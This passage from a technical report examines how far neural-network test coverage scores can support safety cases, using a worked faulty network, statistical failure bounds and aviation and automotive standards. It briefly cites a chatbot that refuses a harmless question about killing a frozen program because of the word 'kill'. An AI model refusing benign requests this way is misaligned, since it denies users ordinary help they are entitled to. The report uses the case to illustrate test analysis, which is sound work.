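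Language models also usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different types of response. A type with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same number of attempts per prompt and the same randomness settings.

When a classifier sorts the responses, its mistakes can account for most of the coverage score. Suppose there are ten response types and a model refuses all 1,000 prompts, so its true coverage is 10%. If the classifier wrongly assigns 0.1% of refusals to each of the other nine types, it is right 99.1% of the time. But each wrong type has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, so the expected score is about 67%. With 10,000 refusals, it would be almost 100%.

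A classifier's misses matter less when a type of response is common. If the classifier misses a fifth of the responses of some type, and the model produces five such responses, the chance of missing all five is 0.03%, assuming independent mistakes. If the model produces just one, the chance of missing it is 20%. Rare and dangerous responses are therefore the most likely to remain uncounted.

Testers can easily correct false alarms by having a person confirm one example of each covered type. Checking an empty type is harder, because the missing example could be among thousands of responses that the classifier assigned to other types. Using coverage to guide a test generator makes false alarms more common, because the generator keeps any prompt whose response is labeled as a new type, including prompts whose responses the classifier mislabels.

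### The reason for an outcome and the chance of an unseen one

Output coverage can support the claim that the tests produced each kind of outcome, or that testers searched for each dangerous kind. It doesn't show that the network produced an outcome for the right reason. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them covers "boat" with every photograph of a harbour. A chatbot may refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill", and this refusal covers the same item as a justified one. The tester can check the supposed reason by changing only that, for example by showing the boat on a trailer instead of in water.

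The absence of an outcome also doesn't prove that it is impossible. In the three-class example, the network didn't mistake any of the 50 cars for a pedestrian. But if it made this mistake with 5% of cars, a random sample of 50 would contain no such mistake about 8% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 6%. If the network made no such mistake on 1,000 random images of cars, the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

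This calculation requires a random sample of the inputs that the system will receive, so it doesn't apply to a search that deliberately alters images. A tester can instead check whether the search can find the outcome by running it on a version of the network known to produce that outcome. Because the search found 500,000 violations in one retinal encoder, finding few in another is stronger evidence that the second encoder has few. To exclude an outcome altogether, developers have to restrict the output, for instance by adding a final step that scales down the total current whenever it would exceed six milliamperes.

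## What a coverage score can support in an argument about safety

Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its developer usually has to explain to a regulator or customer why it is safe enough. The explanation is often a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The evidence includes test results, and developers cite a coverage score to show that the tests were thorough. How much the score supports the argument depends on the argument's other assumptions.

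### The argument from coverage, premise by premise

An argument from full coverage to safety needs five premises:

1. The coverage items are the right ones, so every input that matters in use covers at least one of them.
2. Inputs that cover the same item behave alike: the network is right on all of them or wrong on all of them.
3. The tests covered every item.
4. The oracle judged every test correctly.
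5. The network passed every test.

The conclusion is that failures are unlikely in use. If all five premises held exactly, no input that matters would cause a failure, because each would share an item with a test that passed. The word "unlikely" allows for premises that are only roughly true.

The coverage score shows only that the tests covered every item. No coverage criterion ensures that inputs covering the same item behave alike, a requirement Li and colleagues call homogeneity. Whether inputs behave alike depends on both the network's answers and the correct answers, but almost every criterion uses at most one of these. Input coverage doesn't depend on the network, so a test suite's score would stay the same if a developer swapped the network for one that fails on half of the foggy images. Structural and concept coverage don't depend on the correct answers. If a new requirement made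 the network's answer wrong for half the inputs that activate a neuron, the neuron would still count as covered. Because these scores can be the same whether or not inputs behave alike, they aren't evidence of homogeneity.

Items that combine the correct answer with the network's answer, such as "cyclist classified as pedestrian", are homogeneous by definition, but a full score on them would require the network to make every possible mistake.

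Another option is to count every input as an item. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that runs a network on every point of a grid of inputs, compares its outputs with lookup tables, and stores every deviation. Like dividing the input space into boxes, this is practical only for networks with few input variables. Unless the system rounds its inputs to the grid, the developer also needs an argument about the values between grid points.

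Formal verification can establish homogeneity by proving that a network gives the right output throughout a region. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites such proofs for a network version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It also notes that verification is NP-complete and becomes intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Whether homogeneity is established by exhaustive checking or by proof, the coverage score adds no support for it.

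### A faulty network with full coverage

A small network can show how the argument fails. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer "different" exactly when they differ by at least 0.5. It has three hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The network answers "different" if h1 + h2 − 2h3 is at least 0.5, and "same" otherwise. The sum h1 + h2 equals the distance between the inputs, so the network would always be correct without h3. The fault is the weight of −2 on h3, which lowers the score whenever the inputs add up to more than 1.

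| Test (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | same |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | different |
| (0.1, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | different |

All six answers are correct, and the tests achieve full coverage under a criterion from each family:

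- Input coverage: if the tester divides each input into low and high at 0.5, the tests include all four combinations.
- Structural coverage: every neuron is active on some test, and the tests produce all six feasible on/off patterns. The other two patterns are infeasible because h1 and h2 are never active together.
- Proxy-model coverage: the proxy is the average of the two inputs, and the tests reach all three equal intervals of its range.
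- Concept coverage: h3 exceeds 0.5 only if both inputs do, so a tester could use it to measure the concept "both high". The test (1, 1) covers it.
- Output coverage: the network gives both answers.

However, the network fails on (1, 0.4). The inputs differ by 0.6, but h3 is 0.4, so the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the network outputs "same". The failures fill two triangles. One has corners at (0.75, 0.25), (1, 1/6) and (1, 1/2), and the other is its mirror image. Together they make up 1/12 of the input square and a third of the inputs that should get the answer "different".

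The input (1, 0.4) covers each of the following items, and so does a test that passed:

| Item | Test that passed | Share of the item's inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| First input high, second low | (1, 0) | 1/6 |
| h3 active | (1, 1) | 1/6 |
| h1 and h3 active, h2 inactive | (1, 0.1) | 1/6 |
| Average in the top third | (1, 1) | 1/16 |
| Answer "same" | (0, 0) | 1/10 |

The network is right on every input that covers the concept "both high", so that item is homogeneous. But h3 is also partly active when one input value is high and the other is moderate, and the failures occur in those cases, which no item in the list of concepts covers.

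A ReLU network's score is linear within each on/off pattern, but this doesn't guarantee homogeneity, because a linear score can still cross the threshold. With h1 and h3 active, the score here is 2 − x1 − 3x2, which falls from 0.7 at (1, 0.1) to −0.2 at (1, 0.4).

Smaller items would solve the problem, but a tester who doesn't know the fault has no reason to choose the right size. If the tester divides each input into eight equal intervals, one of the 64 boxes contains all inputs with x1 between 0.875 and 1 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.375. The network fails on every input in that box, so any suite with full coverage finds the fault. With seven intervals or fewer, a suite can have full coverage and miss it. Using eight intervals per input would also give a network with ten inputs about a billion boxes.

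Structural coverage can also find this fault if the criterion is strict enough. An MC/DC-style criterion might require, for each neuron, two tests that produce different answers and differ in whether that neuron is active. The six tests already include such pairs for h1 and h2. Adding (1, 0.9), which the network correctly classifies as "same", completes a pair for h3 with (1, 0). All seven tests pass, but h1 also drops from 1 to 0.1 between (1, 0) and (1, 0.9), which would change the answer even without h3.

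*EQ-Robin* (2025), a paper about testing conventional software, describes a stricter form called unique-cause MC/DC, in which exactly one condition may change. The equivalent here would keep the values of h1 and h2 fixed while h3 becomes active. If the answer changes between two such tests, they expose the fault, because h3 should never affect the answer. For example, the network's answer is "different" for (0.8, 0.2) and "same" for (1, 0.4), although the inputs differ by 0.6 in both cases. In a large layer, such pairs are even rarer than those sign-sign coverage requires.

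### Why random tests support a failure rate

Suppose inputs in use are spread evenly over the square. A random test then misses the failing triangles with probability 11/12, and six random tests all miss them with probability (11/12)⁶, or about 0.59, so six random tests do not reliably find this fault either. But 35 random tests find it with 95% probability, and this calculation holds for any fault that affects 1/12 of the inputs, whatever its shape or position.

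Those 35 tests would reach at most 67% structural coverage, because two of the six on/off patterns occur only when the inputs are exactly equal, which almost never happens at random. But they would probably find the fault that the suite with 100% coverage missed.

More generally, if a network fails on a share p of the inputs in use, n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the same kind of limit on p as for the 50 car images in the three-class example. With 95% confidence, six passes rule out failure rates above 39%, and 35 passes rule out rates above 8.2%. This works even if inputs under the same item behave differently, because a random sample tends to contain failing inputs in proportion to how often they occur.

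Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define the quantity that such tests estimate:

probability of failure per demand = sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the network fails.

A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. The probabilities come from the operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use. A coverage score does not include these probabilities. If the two inputs in the example were nearly always equal, the network would hardly ever fail. If x1 were always 1 and x2 always between 0.2 and 0.4, it would fail every time. The six tests would have the same coverage in both cases.

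*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the highest failure rates that the International Electrotechnical Commission allows at each of its safety integrity levels for parts that operate only occasionally. For each limit, it also gives the number of random tests that must all pass to support that limit with 95% confidence.

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate per use | Random tests needed, all passed |
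|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Random testing becomes impractical when the limit on the failure rate is much lower. Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of one failure per 100 million driving hours for road vehicles. Supporting a claim that a car meets this limit through random testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car.

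Random samples are also hard to obtain. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that most image collections are quota samples, in which someone chooses the classes and then gathers whatever images are convenient. They prove that if nobody knows how the selection relates to the network's accuracy, the worst possible error in the estimate doesn't shrink as the collection grows. Their calculation that a tester would need half of all possible images to estimate accuracy within five percentage points is less convincing, because it assumes a correlation of 0.1 between selecting an image and classifying it correctly. By their own formula, the correlation can't be that high when the sample is a tiny fraction of a huge population.

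Sometimes a random sample is available. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest testing on every X-ray a hospital takes in a year, which works if the next year's X-rays are similar.

A test suite built to achieve coverage is a kind of quota sample. The tester could weight each item's result by how often the item occurs in use, but weighting doesn't correct for a biased choice of tests within an item. In the example, each of the four input combinations makes up a quarter of the square and passes all its tests, so the weighted estimate of accuracy is 100%, while the true accuracy is 91.7%. Choosing inputs at random within each combination would remove this bias, even if the inputs in a combination don't all behave alike.

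Proof can reduce the number of random tests needed. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, h3 is zero and the network computes the distance between the inputs exactly, so it is always correct in that half of the square. Only the other half needs testing. The failure rate there is 1/6, so 17 random tests, instead of 35, find the fault with 95% probability.

### Rare conditions and visible gaps

Coverage helps most where random testing is weak. Suppose heavy snow appears in one of every 10,000 images and a pedestrian detector always fails in it. A random sample of 1,000 images has less than a 10% chance of including heavy snow, and a tester would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance. If "heavy snow" is a coverage item, a single image that covers it will reveal the failure, because the detector fails on all such images.

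If a network fails on only some images taken under a rare condition, a tester needs more than one such image. Suppose fog appears in 1% of images. A random sample of 600 then contains about six in fog, and even if the network passes all six, its failure rate in fog could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). If the tester instead collects 300 random images of fog and the network passes them all, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Testers can therefore use coverage to find the conditions that need their own sample, and random sampling within each condition to put a limit on its failure rate.

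Drawing a conclusion from a gap in coverage requires fewer assumptions than drawing one from a full score. If no test contains fog at night, the developer has no direct evidence about how the network behaves in those conditions, whether or not images of fog at night are alike. The tester only has to show that the condition can occur and that it matters. Adding one image closes the gap but provides very little evidence, so a safety case should report the number of tests for each coverage item as well as the score.

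### What each family can support

Rueß and Burton recommend that developers search a safety case for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim, and then remove each one or show that it is irrelevant. The table gives the main defeater for each family of criteria and another family that can help address it.

| Family | Claim that a full score supports | Claim that a gap supports | Main defeater | Useful partner |
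|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The tests include every listed condition or combination | No test shows this condition | The input model omits a factor that causes failures | Proxy-model |
| Structural | The tests put the listed parts of the network into every listed state | No test shows what the network does in this state | Right and wrong answers can come from the same state | Input |
| Proxy-model | The tests reach every listed region or state of the proxy | No test falls in this region | The proxy omits a detail that matters to the task | Input or structural |
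| Concept | The tests evoke every listed concept | No test evoked this concept strongly | The direction responds to something else, or the network doesn't use it | Input or output |
| Output | The tests produce every listed outcome | No test produced this outcome | The network produces the outcome for the wrong reason | Input or concept |

Input coverage and proxy-model coverage complement each other. A proxy can learn differences that nobody named, but it can also drop small details that named factors can preserve, such as a distant pedestrian. Structural coverage can reveal that a network reaches an unusual state, and the input model then helps the tester describe which situations cause it. Structural coverage also registers changes in the network when a developer retrains it, while an input proxy doesn't.

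Output coverage shows whether a driving system ever braked, but not in which situations. To find that out, a tester can measure coverage of combinations of outputs and input conditions. Concept coverage can help check why the system braked, provided the tester has shown that the concept affects the output.

The example network fails on 1/6 of the inputs with x1 high and x2 low. It fails on half of those that also give a reading above 0.25 for "both high", an odd reading when one input is low. A single random test from the combined item is therefore three times as likely to find the fault as one from the first item alone. The combined item still contains both passing and failing inputs, and crossing two criteria multiplies the number of items to cover.

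Two families can also share a weakness. If the training data contains no snow, a proxy that learns from that data may have no region for it, and the neurons' training ranges won't reflect it either. Goldman and Tsotsos raise this problem for neuron coverage, where a high score may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set.

### Carrying over the role of MC/DC

The strongest precedent for using structural coverage as safety evidence comes from conventional software. ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, requires developers to measure structural coverage to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the software has no unintended functions. The standard lists statement, branch and MC/DC coverage. If coverage is too low, developers must add tests or explain why more tests are unnecessary.

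In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examine whether this requirement can apply to learned models. They find that MC/DC works directly for decision trees, which consist of explicit conditions. They conclude that the listed criteria don't apply directly to neural networks but that similar ones can serve the same purpose, and they mention neuron coverage and the MC/DC criteria of Sun and colleagues.

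Salay and Czarnecki keep the coverage requirement but add that any new tests must meet the same requirements as the rest of the data. This safeguard is useful because testers can easily raise structural coverage with unrealistic images. Structural coverage is only one part of their proposal, which also requires developers to check that the data covers the input domain and to analyse why each test passed or failed. They don't specify which network coverage criterion to use or what score is enough.

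Sun and colleagues also start from the role of MC/DC in safety standards. They concede that it is debatable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, but argue that high coverage can increase users' confidence and that coverage-guided testing can help developers compare networks in a safety argument. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which has several of the same authors, makes the stronger claim that high coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected bugs. The experiments on equal-sized test suites give this claim little support.

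The comparison with MC/DC also leaves out the link between code and requirements, which makes coverage informative in conventional software. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that DO-178, the aviation software standard, requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. If tests based on the requirements never run a line, the developer can ask whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. A coverage criterion for neural networks can pair tests the way MC/DC does, but it can't link neurons to requirements.

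Rueß and Burton are more sceptical. They exaggerate when they write that a single test trivially achieves full neuron coverage, since the example network needs at least two because h1 and h2 are never active together. They also warn that the number of cases MC/DC requires could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Their most important objection is that nobody knows how to measure how much a coverage score adds to confidence in a safety case. But they see a possible step forward in a safety case built around the testing toolkit nn-dependability-kit, because that safety case states which safety goal each metric supports and why.

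### Current standards and safety cases

Aviation guidance on machine learning applies the idea of coverage mainly to data. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* summarises a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean that divides verification into three parts. The data should have a traceable origin and cover the intended operating conditions, the learning process should be repeatable and converge, and developers should verify the finished model's performance.

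EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA acknowledges that the limits from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. A coverage score doesn't provide a tighter limit, because it doesn't estimate performance on new inputs.

Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reports that the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE found existing aeronautical standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. They then began drafting a joint standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while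 the page for EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the working group responsible, has listed 31 December 2026.

Research on safety cases has also moved away from treating coverage as stand-alone evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include test coverage among the deterministic evidence in traditional safety cases. Such evidence is persuasive when a system has a precise specification and predictable behaviour, which they argue modern AI systems often lack. Developers may discover a model's abilities only after training, and there may be no agreed correct answer against which to judge a test, which undermines the premise that the oracle is right. A supplier may also update a model without the system owner's control, so earlier test results may no longer apply to the model in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues therefore combine several kinds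 of evidence, including experiments, formal methods, expert judgement and operational data.

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to quantify what evidence from development contributes to a safety argument. The method starts with partial confidence in the network, which developers justify by how they built and verified it. It then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence, and updates the result as the network passes tests in operation.

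Suppose a system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and the developers have a confidence c that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining probability lies just above the limit of one in 1,000. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the limit is

c × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (c × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.999ⁿ).

Reaching 95% confidence takes 3,270 demands without a failure if c is 50%, and 830 if c is 90%. The calculation assumes that the demands are independent and that neither the network nor the way people use it changes.

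If a high coverage score justified raising c from 50% to 90%, it would be worth about 2,440 tests. To justify that increase, the developers would need evidence, such as records showing that earlier networks with high coverage met their required failure rates much more often than comparable networks with low coverage.
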